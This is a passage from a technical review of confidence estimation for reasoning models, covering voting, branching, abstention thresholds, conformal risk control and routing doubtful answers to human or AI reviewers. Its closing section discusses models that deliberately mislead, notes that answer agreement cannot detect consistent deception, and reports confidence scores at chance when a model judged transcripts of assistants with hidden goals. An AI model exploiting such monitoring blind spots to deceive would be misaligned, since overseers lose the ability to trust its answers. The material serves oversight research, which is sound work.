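Several chains can share their first part instead of each starting from the beginning. Al-Khalili and colleagues generate up to 2,048 tokens, always taking the most likely next token, then find the position where the model was least confident and sample 32 continuations from there.

Compared with 32 separate chains, this method used 3% to 30% fewer tokens and took 38% to 57% less time. Accuracy rose in five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, fell in three and stayed the same in one. The largest loss was 4.8 points, for DeepSeek-8B on GPQA Diamond, and the largest gain was 4.0 points, for Phi-4-reasoning-plus on AIME 2025.

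Sharing the start can't explain all the savings. Qwen3-8B saved about 6,000 tokens per chain on AIME 2024, but the shared part is at most 2,048 tokens long, so the continuations must also have been shorter.

Branching is riskier for estimating uncertainty than for choosing an answer, and Al-Khalili and colleagues tested only the latter. If S is the shared start and R the whole chain, the disagreement between chains splits into two parts:

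I(A; R | x) = I(A; S | x) + I(A; R | S, x)

Branches that continue from one shared start measure only the uncertainty that arises after it. A model might choose between two methods in its first few hundred tokens, with each method nearly always leading to a different answer. Branches that start after that choice will nearly all agree, even when separate chains would split 60–40. A vote share from branches therefore needs its own calibration, and separate chains are safer for detecting a misread question or a bad choice of method.

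### Refusing when the budget is too small

When the votes remain split, a system can stop sampling and decline to answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, base this decision on the gap between the shares of the top two answers. The version they recommend for practical use subtracts a margin of error from the gap:

lower estimate = gap − 2 √(σ²/t)

where t is the number of chains so far and σ² is the estimated variance of the gap for a single chain. If the lower estimate reaches a threshold, the system looks for a run of matching answers and then returns the most common answer overall. If it hasn't reached the threshold by a set point, the system checks whether the remaining budget could settle the question, and refuses if not.

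For the nine finished chains in the earlier example, the gap is 0.44 and the margin is 0.55, so the lower estimate is −0.11, well below the threshold of 0.3 that Liu and colleagues used with a real model. When all the chains agree, the estimated variance and the margin are both zero, however few chains there are, so the rule needs a minimum sample size.

They tested the rule on Qwen2.5-7B, which isn't a reasoning model, with 80 questions from each of two datasets and a limit of 16 samples:

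| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy on those questions | 93.8% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy of a 16-sample vote on all questions | 88.8% | 73.8% |
| Average samples per question | 6.21 | 7.76 |
| Refused questions that the vote had right | 10 of 15 | 26 of 40 |

On both datasets, the 16-sample vote was correct for about two thirds of the questions that the system refused to answer under this rule. The gains in accuracy are also statistically uncertain because there were so few questions.

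Refusing to answer doesn't explain the savings either. A simpler rule that stops when three answers in a row agree matched the accuracy of the full vote on every question, using an average of 4.26 samples on GSM8K and 6.04 on MATH. Refusal is useful only if someone can act on it, for example by sending the question to a stronger model.

Liu and colleagues also have a version with a mathematical guarantee that the returned answer is usually the one the model gives most often, but it needs too many samples to be practical for long chains. With a gap of 0.4 between the top two answers, it needs about 2,000 samples to confirm a clear lead, and even with a gap of 0.8 it needs about 200. Like Adaptive-Consistency, it does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

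### Semantic entropy from a few samples

With two samples, the entropy computed from answer counts can only be zero, if the answers match, or 0.69 nats, if they don't. It is also zero for ten matching answers, even though they are much stronger evidence of agreement than two.

The Bayesian estimator from Ciosek and colleagues starts with a prior over the probabilities of the possible meanings, updates it with the samples, and averages the entropy over the updated distribution. With two possible meanings and a uniform prior, two matching answers give an expected entropy of 0.46 nats, and ten give 0.25. Because the estimate accounts for the number of samples, it is useful when an early-stopping rule has drawn different numbers of chains for different questions. The estimator can also determine when to stop, with sampling continuing until the uncertainty about the entropy is small enough.

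The estimator also uses the probability of each sampled text. If the model gives "It's Paris" a probability of 0.8, the meaning "Paris" has a probability of at least 0.8, so the entropy can't be very high. A single sample is enough to get this information. A set of 200 prompts without correctness labels shows how many meanings to expect.

In tests with three non-reasoning models on four datasets, the method matched the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy using 59% as many samples. With two samples per question, its AUROC averaged 0.749, compared with 0.677 for counting. With five samples, the gap narrowed to 0.781 versus 0.765.

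Much of this gain is unlikely to carry over to reasoning models. A whole chain's probability is too small to give a useful lower bound on the probability of its answer, and the answer-token probability applies only to that one chain. Ciosek and colleagues say that using the text probabilities was key to their results. Without those probabilities, two samples give only two possible scores.

### Costs side by side

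The table counts generation beyond the one chain that any answer needs. The labelled-data column leaves out the questions needed for calibration.

| Method | Extra generation | Access | Labelled data | Where it stops improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vote | K − 1 chains | Text | None | Accuracy often levels off after 5 to 10 chains, while the ranking of answers can improve for longer |
| Vote share plus stated confidence | One or more chains | Text | None | Most of the gain comes from the second chain |
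| Semantic entropy by counting | K − 1 chains, plus grouping | Text | None | At errors that every chain repeats |
| Bayesian semantic entropy | None or a few chains, plus grouping | Token probabilities | None, but 200 sample prompts | Little better than counting by five samples |
| Trace confidence | None | Token probabilities | None | May add little to chain length |
| Probe | None | Hidden states | Yes | May add little once several votes are available |
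| Second model | One or more chains from that model | Text | None | At errors that both models share |
| Adaptive-Consistency | At least 3 chains at a threshold of 0.95 | Text | None | Once the favorite is clear, right or wrong |
| Decision from the first chain | None for accepted answers | Token probabilities | Yes | At wrong answers whose first chain looks reliable |
| Branching | Up to 32 continuations in the tests | Token probabilities and control of the prefix | None | At disagreements that arise before the branch |
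| Sampling with refusal | Up to 15 samples in the tests | Text | Some, to tune the thresholds | At wrong answers with a clear lead |

For a first system, two complete chains, each with a stated confidence, are a good minimum, and four allow a more detailed vote share. Further chains should go to questions where a better answer is worth their price.

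## Testing the estimate and setting a threshold for abstention

The simplest use of a confidence score is to decide when not to answer. The system returns an answer if its score reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and on how often answers with a given score are right.

### Coverage and selective risk

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, define coverage (the share of questions answered) and selective risk (the error rate on those questions) with a variable g, which is 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains:

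coverage = E[g]

selective risk = E[loss · g] / E[g]

where E is the average over questions and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises the risk too. The risk–coverage curve plots one against the other for every threshold. A score that carries no information gives a flat line at the overall error rate, while a perfect score keeps the risk at zero until the system has answered every question it gets right.

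Suppose a system draws five chains for each of 1,000 labelled questions. The last two columns show what happens if it accepts every answer down to that row:

| Votes for the plurality answer | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 470 | 94% | 50% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 200 | 130 | 65% | 70% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 200 | 90 | 45% | 90% | 23.3% |
| 2 or fewer | 100 | 20 | 20% | 100% | 29.0% |

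The unanimous answers have an error rate of 6%, so no threshold on the votes can bring the risk below that. On hard questions, high-agreement answers can be wrong far more often. Ding found that 48% of them were wrong for GPT-4.1.

The curve depends on the model's accuracy as well as the score, so a more accurate model can have a lower curve even if its score ranks answers worse. To compare two scores, one should compute both curves on the same answers.

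### The threshold that follows from the costs

Say that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p > L/(1 + L). If a wrong answer costs three times what a right one gains, the system should answer only when p exceeds 0.75. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use this rule to score models, and point out that paying 0.75 points for each abstention creates the same incentive as charging 3 for each error. (An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), gives the penalty for a 0.75 threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

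Abstaining may also carry a penalty. If it loses A points, the threshold falls to (L − A)/(1 + L), so with L = 3 and A = 0.2 it is 0.70. The penalty for a wrong answer can also depend on which answer is given. Abdaljalil and colleagues treat wrongly supporting a scientific claim as worse than wrongly rejecting one. If a wrong "yes" loses 9 points, a wrong "no" loses 1, and abstaining loses none, the thresholds are 0.9 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no".

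All of this assumes that p is the probability of being right, which a raw vote share is not. In the table, four votes out of five give a share of 0.8, which is above 0.75, but those answers are right only 65% of the time, so each one loses 0.40 points on average. Accepting only unanimous answers earns 470 − 3 × 30 = 380 points, and accepting the four-vote answers as well lowers the total to 300. Vote share can also understate accuracy, as Nakkiran and colleagues found for base models on grade-school problems, and a raw threshold then rejects answers worth giving.

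The looser rule has a selective risk of 14.3%, well below the 25% at which the system would break even. It is still the worse rule, because that average includes the reliable unanimous answers, which offset the losses on the other 200. A rule should accept a group of answers only if that group's own error rate is below 25%.

Kalai and colleagues also tested abstention based on agreement between two responses. They used 4,326 factual questions from SimpleQA and four reasoning models from 2025. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two responses were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first response, and otherwise it abstained. Their reported scores imply the following figures, which rounding could shift by a point or two:

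| Model | Coverage, one response | Selective risk, one response | Coverage, with check | Selective risk, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 28% | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 47% | 56% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 49% | 51% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 45% | 54% | 37% |

The check reduced the risk for every model, but with a three-point penalty for each error, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 would still have scored lower than a system that never answered.

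In a second experiment, the prompt stated the scoring rule. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but without the check all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A model's own decision to abstain therefore needs testing as much as any other signal. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests stating several thresholds in turn and comparing accuracy and error rates.

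### Setting the threshold on labelled questions

1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble those the system will face. Split them into three sets, keeping near-duplicates together.
2. Run the complete system on all of them, with the same model version, prompt, temperature, token limit and stopping rule as in use. Score the answer that a user would see.
3. Fit a calibration map on the first set. With five chains, a table of accuracy by vote count is enough. For a finer score, logistic or isotonic regression will do.
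4. Choose the threshold on the second set, either from the costs or by looking for the highest coverage that meets a target risk with some room to spare.
5. Fix everything, run the rule on the third set, and count the errors among the accepted answers.

The third set is necessary because the threshold that scores best on any one set does so partly by chance. If errors are equally bad on every question, one can skip the map and pick the threshold that scores highest on labelled data. The map is worth fitting when how bad an error is varies between questions or when people will read the number.

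Good calibration doesn't make up for poor ranking here. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) fitted a regression to three counts from each chain: its tokens, its self-directed questions and its uses of "Wait". For DeepSeek-R1-70B on clinical questions, the resulting score had a calibration error of 0.014, compared with 0.051 for semantic entropy from ten responses. But it ranked answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.793 against 0.837.

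Now suppose the rule accepts 200 answers from the third set and 6 of them are wrong. The observed risk is 3%, but the true risk could easily be higher. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the error rate r at which 6 or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ C(200, i) rⁱ (1 − r)²⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to 6

The solution is about 0.058, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is just under 6%. This supports a claim that the risk is below 6%, but not that it is below 5%, which would require at most 4 errors in 200 answers. With 30 errors in 1,000 answers, which is also a 3% error rate, the bound would be about 4%.

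A low target error rate requires a lot of data. Even with no errors, it takes 59 accepted answers to bring the bound below 5% and 299 to bring it below 1%. Only accepted answers count, so at 50% coverage one needs about twice as many labelled questions. The answers must also be independent, so ten runs on each of 20 questions don't count as 200 answers.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, a method from Angelopoulos and colleagues, chooses the threshold and provides a guarantee in one step. In its original form it needs a loss that can never rise as the threshold gets stricter. For abstention, the loss can be 1 if the system gives a wrong answer, and 0 if it gives a right answer or abstains. With n labelled questions and a target α, one takes the loosest threshold at which

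(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next question is then at most α. The added 1 allows for the model answering that question wrong.

This controls the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, not the share of given answers that are wrong. If the system answers 200 of 400 labelled questions and gets 6 wrong, the left side is 7/401, or 1.7%, but the error rate among the answers given is 6/200, or 3%.

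*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that targets selective risk directly. It computes the Clopper–Pearson bound at 100 candidate thresholds and takes the loosest one whose bound meets the target. Testing that many thresholds makes it more likely that one whose true risk is above the target will pass by chance. It is safer to start from a strict threshold that still accepts a reasonable number of answers, loosen it step by step, and stop when the bound first exceeds the target.

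Both versions assume that the labelled questions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Questions drawn independently from the same source satisfy this assumption. It fails if users start asking harder questions or if the provider updates the model.

A change in the mix of questions can break the guarantee. Suppose the selective risk is 2% on easy questions and 15% on hard ones. The overall risk is 4.6% if a fifth of the accepted answers are to hard questions, and 8.5% if half are. When Salem and colleagues changed the mix of groups moderately, the risk under a single threshold exceeded the target in up to 47% of trials.

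To remedy this, they set a separate threshold for each group and use a stricter bound to allow for testing several groups at once. On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B then never exceeded the target in 500 trials, but coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with one threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the method either abstained on every question or, for Llama, still slightly exceeded the target. They scored answers by the probability of the chosen option, not by votes among reasoning chains.

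This kind of guarantee can't improve the score. In the five-chain example, no vote threshold brings the risk down to 5%, so the only way to meet that target is to abstain on every question.

Conformal prediction, a related method, returns a set of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. Testoni and Calixto aimed for 90% on clinical questions and built the sets from 20 sampled responses per question. DeepSeek-R1-70B reached 93.8% with 1.18 answers per set on average. Llama-3.1-70B reached 85.5% with 1.08 answers per set, and missed the target in all six specialties. Testoni and Calixto attribute the shortfall to overconfidence and to poor generalization from the calibration questions to the test questions. Repeated errors may also contribute, since a set built from samples can't include the right answer if the model never gives it.

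### Using a threshold on another model or topic

A threshold can fail on a different model even when the score still ranks answers well, as happened when Althoubi applied the six-signal score fitted on Gemma-3 to Olmo-3. The table gives the calibration error, followed by the AUROC, for every pairing of the three model families:

| Fitted on | Applied to Gemma-3 | Applied to Olmo-3 | Applied to Qwen3 |
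|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.148, 0.819 | 0.343, 0.837 | 0.142, 0.728 |
| Olmo-3 | 0.264, 0.813 | 0.097, 0.870 | 0.152, 0.843 |
| Qwen3 | 0.189, 0.806 | 0.097, 0.864 | 0.099, 0.843 |

Calibration was worst when the score fitted on Gemma-3 was used on Olmo-3. The transferred scores still mostly ranked answers well, and only the Gemma-3 score on Qwen3 had an AUROC below 0.8. Calibration doesn't always suffer, since the Qwen3 score was as well calibrated on Olmo-3 as Olmo-3's own. But one can't tell whether a score will stay calibrated on a new model without labelled answers from that model, and anyone who has those might as well refit the score.

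Calibration also varies by topic within one model. Testoni and Calixto found that DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-70B on pediatrics questions (about 89% against 85%) but worse calibrated. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a model trained on biomedical text, had the highest accuracy on questions about procedures, but also the worst calibration and ranking on them. A threshold that works across a whole medical test may therefore let through too many errors in one specialty.

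### The ceiling that lucky guesses put on AUROC

On a multiple-choice test, a model that doesn't know the answer still picks the right option some of the time, and its output gives no way to tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi derives a limit on AUROC from this. Let a be the model's accuracy, c the chance of guessing right, and f the fraction of questions whose answer the model knows. (Althoubi writes K for this fraction, but K already stands for the number of chains.) If the model guesses at random on the rest, then

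a = f + (1 − f)c, which gives f = (a − c)/(1 − c)

Of the right answers, a share f/a comes from knowledge and (1 − f)c/a from luck. At best, a score ranks every known answer above every wrong one, and ranks a lucky guess above a wrong answer half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

f/a + (1 − f)c/(2a)

Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA Diamond, which has four options, so f = (0.386 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.181. Known answers make up 47% of its right answers and lucky guesses 53%, which puts the ceiling on AUROC at 0.47 + 0.53/2 = 0.735. Agreement among its chains had an AUROC of 0.605, which is 45% of the way from 0.5 (guessing) to that ceiling, compared with 21% of the way from 0.5 to 1.

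Luck matters much less on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options. The ceiling there was at least 0.98 for all eight models, so AUROCs from the two tests aren't directly comparable.

All 16 AUROCs for agreement on these two tests were at least 0.094 below their ceilings. But the formula assumes that the model never does worse than chance on any question, which is false if the model strongly prefers a wrong answer. Suppose a model knows 30% of the answers, guesses among four options on 40% of the questions, and always picks the same wrong option on the other 30%. Its accuracy is 40%, and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.75. A score that ranked the known answers first, the guesses second and the repeated errors last would have an AUROC of 0.94. Agreement can't produce this ranking, because it scores repeated errors as highly as known answers, but a probe or a second model might.

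### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes abstaining is the only right response. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at the prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. If every chain assumed the same weight, they would all agree on a dose, and the vote share would be 1.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with missing facts, false premises or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with reasoning training, s1 and a distilled DeepSeek-R1, abstained 24% less on average than versions without it. Allowing more reasoning tokens raised accuracy but generally reduced abstention further. The chains often expressed doubt and then ended in a definite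 answer, so counting final answers can miss that doubt.

Telling the model that it may abstain helps only partly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, instructed five reasoning models not to add assumptions and to write "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. On competition problems altered to have no solution, the models correctly abstained 17% (R1-Distill-Llama-8B) to 54% (Qwen3-14B) of the time. On simpler word problems, the range was 31% to 82%.

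The models failed either by revisiting the problem until they hit the 10,000-token limit or by making up the missing information. In one chain, the model added a $9.99 handling charge that the question never mentioned and calculated a saving from it. The charge may be memorized from the original problem, in which case other chains could make up a similar one. Liu, Liu and colleagues did not measure how often separate chains agree on an invented answer, so the effect on vote share is unknown.

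They found that a probe on the hidden states could usually distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems, with accuracy above 80% for most models by the end of the chain. Using such a signal to interrupt the model and prompt it to abstain raised the abstention rate on the altered competition problems to between 61% and 78%. Accuracy on the answerable versions changed by between −2.5 and +0.7 points.

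More recent models show the same weakness. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* that reasoning models from six families abstained less reliably than people, and that reasoning training widened the gap between answering and abstaining. The models detected that information was missing within at most about the first quarter of the chain, but continued reasoning. A training reward that penalizes reasoning beyond that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened chains by 44% in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

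A model can also learn to decide whether to attempt a question before it starts solving it. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to choose between solving a question and delegating it. They scored the choices with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives both choices equal weight. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B scored 0.80 after training, compared with 0.78 for self-consistency and 0.75 for semantic entropy, both from five answers. The decision took only about 151 tokens. But a mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one of five attempts was right, which is too lenient when errors are serious. The model also outputs only a choice, without a probability, so a user can't adjust the threshold.

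A system that votes should count responses such as "not enough information" as a separate answer. If six chains end with 204 and four end with "a value is missing", the vote share is 0.6, but discarding the four raises it to 1. The labelled questions should also include unanswerable ones, in about the proportion expected in use. Suppose a system accepts 500 of 950 answerable questions and gets 15 wrong, so its risk is 3%. If it also gives definite answers to 25 of 50 unanswerable questions, the risk rises to 40/525, or 7.6%.

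### A checklist for judging a published method

Several of these checks come from Althoubi's recommendations.

1. Did the researchers test reasoning models with long chains, and do they give the model version, temperature, token limit and number of chains?
2. How many wrong answers does the test contain, and do the confidence intervals come from resampling questions, not individual runs?
3. On each dataset, what share of runs gave a usable answer, and what share hit the token limit?
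4. Does the grader favor answers of a certain length? Althoubi cites work by Santilli and colleagues in which token count looked like a competitive confidence score when word overlap decided correctness, and came last when the grader ignored length.
5. Does the method beat chain length alone, and vote share at the same total cost?
6. For multiple-choice questions, how far is the AUROC from the guessing ceiling, and did the researchers shuffle the options?
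7. How well does the score work on unanimous answers?
8. Did the researchers choose the weights, the hidden layer or the direction of the signal using the test questions? Results on another benchmark and another model family are more convincing.
9. Do they report coverage and selective risk at a threshold fixed in advance, with an upper bound on the risk?
10. Does the test include questions with no answer, and does a confident answer to one count as an error?

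## Sending doubtful answers to a reviewer

Instead of abstaining, a system can escalate a doubtful answer by passing it to a person, a stronger model or a formal checker, such as a program that verifies every step of a proof. The threshold is set as it is for abstention, except that a penalty for the resources a review uses replaces the penalty for giving no answer. If a formal checker takes little compute, it can check every answer, and the system doesn't need a confidence score. The score matters when there isn't enough capacity to review every answer.

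### A review budget

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers have time for 150 answers, so the system sends them the 150 with the lowest scores. If these contain 60 of the errors and the reviewers correct them all, the other 40 errors remain among the 850 answers released without review, an error rate of 4.7%.

Now suppose that half of the errors are wrong consensus and the system ranks answers only by agreement. Those 50 errors don't reach a reviewer as long as at least 150 other answers show some disagreement. If the queue contains 60% of the other 50 errors, the reviewers correct 30 and miss 70:

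| How the system picks 150 answers | Errors reviewed | Errors released | Error rate among the 850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 15 | 85 | 10.0% |
| By score, no wrong consensus | 60 | 40 | 4.7% |
| By agreement, half the errors wrong consensus | 30 | 70 | 8.2% |
| The same, with every other error in the queue | 50 | 50 | 5.9% |

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they catch only 80% of the 60 errors in the second row, another 12 wrong answers go out with their approval, for a total of 52.

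In real data, more than half of the errors can have high agreement. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. Despite the title, the models answered questions rather than judging other models' work. The researchers took 200 questions from each of four datasets and altered each one in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options. They measured how consistent the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1.

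Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. A filter at 0.8 would pass 89.7% of the answers and lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Reviewers would receive the remaining tenth, which contains 40% of the errors. A stricter threshold would hardly help, because most of the errors that pass at 0.8 would pass at any threshold. The 23,170 observations come from only 800 questions, so the percentages are less precise than the number of observations suggests. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring the share of consistent errors on a small labelled sample before relying on such a filter in a new field.

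### Auditing confident answers at random

Reviewers who see only low-scoring answers can't tell whether the other 850 contain 5 errors or 70, so they also need to check a random sample of the confident answers. If they check 100 and find no errors, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate is about 3%, with 95% confidence, or about 25 errors among the 850. If the true rate were 1%, they would find no errors 37% of the time. At the 8.2% error rate in the third row, they would find about eight errors on average and would almost certainly find at least one.

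Auditing ten answers a day for ten days gives the same bound as auditing a hundred at once, as long as the model, the prompt and the mix of questions stay the same. Mixing the audited answers into the ordinary queue also helps, because reviewers then don't know which answers had high scores.

### Why a good ranking can fail to route

A system that escalates also needs a reviewer who does better than the model on the answers it receives. Ding simulated a cascade on GPQA Diamond that moved from cheaper to more expensive GPT-4.1 models when agreement was low:

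| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always the smallest model | 0.30 |
| Always the mid-sized model | 0.40 |
| Always the largest model | 0.33 |
| Random routing, at best | 0.34 |
| Routing by agreement, at best | 0.36 |
| Perfect routing | 0.44 |

Routing by agreement was slightly better than random routing, but using the mid-sized model for every question was better still. Ding attributes this to the cascade sending hard questions to the largest model, which was overconfident and no more accurate. None of these models is a reasoning model. Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once the samples agreed used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate.

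Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible rule for a cascade of two models. If the first model has probability p₁ of being right on a question, the second has probability p₂, and c is the cost of calling the second, the system should escalate when

p₂ − p₁ > c

A confidence score estimates only p₁. Ranking questions by p₁ is enough if it puts them in the same order as p₁ − p₂, as it does when the second model is equally reliable on every question. It can fail when the second model is a specialist that is good at only some kinds of question. Suppose there are equal numbers of three kinds of question:

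| Questions | First model right | Second model right | Gain from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| Medium | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Hard | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

The first model alone is right 60% of the time. A score that ranks the three groups perfectly sends the hard questions to the second model first, which costs money and leaves accuracy at 60%. Sending the medium questions instead would raise it to 70%. Wrong answer keys can cause similar waste in an evaluation, because neither model will appear to do well on the affected questions.

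One remedy is to estimate p₂ as well, using labelled questions that both the model and the reviewer have answered. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) describes a cascade that predicts the larger model's confidence without running it. This cascade sent up to 42.5% fewer questions to the larger model, though the tests covered only classification tasks and models from the same family.

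### People as reviewers

The same problem can arise with human reviewers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 responses per question from GPT-5-mini with answers from 420 people recruited online, using questions on science, fact-finding, long texts and detecting deception. The most common answer was right 68.9% of the time for the model and 49.9% for the people. Sending doubtful questions to people raised accuracy only to 69.3%, a gain that could be due to chance.

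The model tended to get questions wrong when its confidence was low. It was right on only 37.7% of 122 low-confidence questions, but people were right on only 35.2% of them. Sending each question to whichever of the two would get it right would have reached 53.3%, so people could correct some of the model's errors, but the confidence score didn't indicate which ones. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have helped much more.

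Routing worked better in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study close to a deployed use. A fact-checking model checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses to users by searching the web and giving a verdict on each. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the vote share as its confidence. They sent sentences with a vote share of 0.62 or less to people.

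The model was right on 60.5% of these 280 sentences and the people's majority verdict on 71.3%, so using the majority verdict for them raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences, which slightly overstates the gain, but a range of thresholds gave one. As in the budget example, reviewers saw about 15% of the items. These figures imply that the queue contained just under half of the model's errors, and that nearly 8% of the verdicts released without review were wrong.

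### What to show the reviewer

Showing reviewers the model's verdict and how sure it is can mislead them when the model is wrong. Jain and colleagues tested this by giving separate groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's output. On sentences the model got wrong, people who saw its verdict and confidence did worse than people with no help. Adding the model's reasoning didn't prevent this.

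Showing reviewers search results and quoted evidence, without a verdict, worked best. This raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right, and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. With this help and several reviewers per sentence, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. In a later round, when reviewers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together lowered accuracy.

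When the votes are split, another option is to show the reviewer the two leading answers. Xu and colleagues tried something similar by showing people the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

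This evidence favors using the confidence score to choose which answers to send to reviewers but hiding the score from them, so they can form their own view from the question and the sources.

### Panels of AI judges

Human reviews are expensive, so many systems use a panel of language models as judges and trust a verdict when most of them agree. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much that agreement is worth. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, which chose the better of two responses. The judges' errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.21. The number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is

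n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten judges this is about 3.5. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

Stronger judges were more accurate but shared more of their errors. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, with an error correlation of 0.56. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and by the formula they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority verdict was still right 93.3% of the time, better than any other panel in the comparison. A panel with correlated errors can still be accurate, but its unanimous verdict adds much less to one judge's opinion than it would if the judges were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge outperformed the whole panel.

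Treating each vote as independent can also make one system look better than another without enough evidence. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues simulated, a test that did this showed a significant difference that disappeared when they counted each example once.

A panel can also escalate some of its unanimous verdicts. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a system that identifies "accept" verdicts with a high risk of shared error and checks those claims against sources.

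### Evidence from medicine

Sampling can rank medical answers well by how likely they are to be correct. Testoni and Calixto report an AUROC of 0.861 for semantic entropy from ten responses by the reasoning model s1.1-32B, slightly higher than for DeepSeek-R1-70B. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered only about half of the obstetrics and gynecology questions correctly, but its semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other model's.

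Some topics need review whatever the score. On speech and language pathology, each of the ten models answered only 27% to 35% of the four-option questions correctly. Testoni and Calixto have not yet tested whether the flagged questions are the ones clinicians would want to check.

Agreement also overstated accuracy on harder clinical problems. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were overconfident by this measure despite low accuracy, and that smaller models were worse.

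Comparing whole models by consistency can also be misleading. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to write something that met a criterion and then judge whether it did. Models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of a set of mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This pattern held across models but not across medical concepts within a model. The result is therefore a reason not to choose a model for its consistency, but it doesn't show that agreement is a bad signal for individual answers. The study also measured agreement between writing and judging, not vote share.

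The decision to send an answer to a reviewer shouldn't be left to the model alone. *CLEAR* (2026) tested models on medical questions and found that they declined to answer least often when the option to decline was worded as asking others for help. A fixed rule outside the model avoids this problem.

### What agreement can tell an overseer

Someone overseeing a model may also worry that it will deliberately mislead people. Agreement measures only how consistent the model's answers are, so a model that reliably gives the same misleading answer looks as certain as one that reliably gives the right answer. Semantic entropy was not meant to catch falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward.

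The same difficulty arises even without deception, with false beliefs that many people hold. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about such beliefs, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy from five samples, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on the hidden states.

Confidence is also unreliable when a model judges whether another model is being deceptive. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini 306 transcripts of AI assistants, some of which had hidden goals or promoted false answers. Its verdicts were right 76.8% of the time, but every confidence score they tried had an AUROC of about 0.50, roughly the same as chance. These scores therefore can't identify which verdicts a person should check. For most transcripts they had only one combined confidence figure, so this is a weaker test of agreement than of confidence in general.

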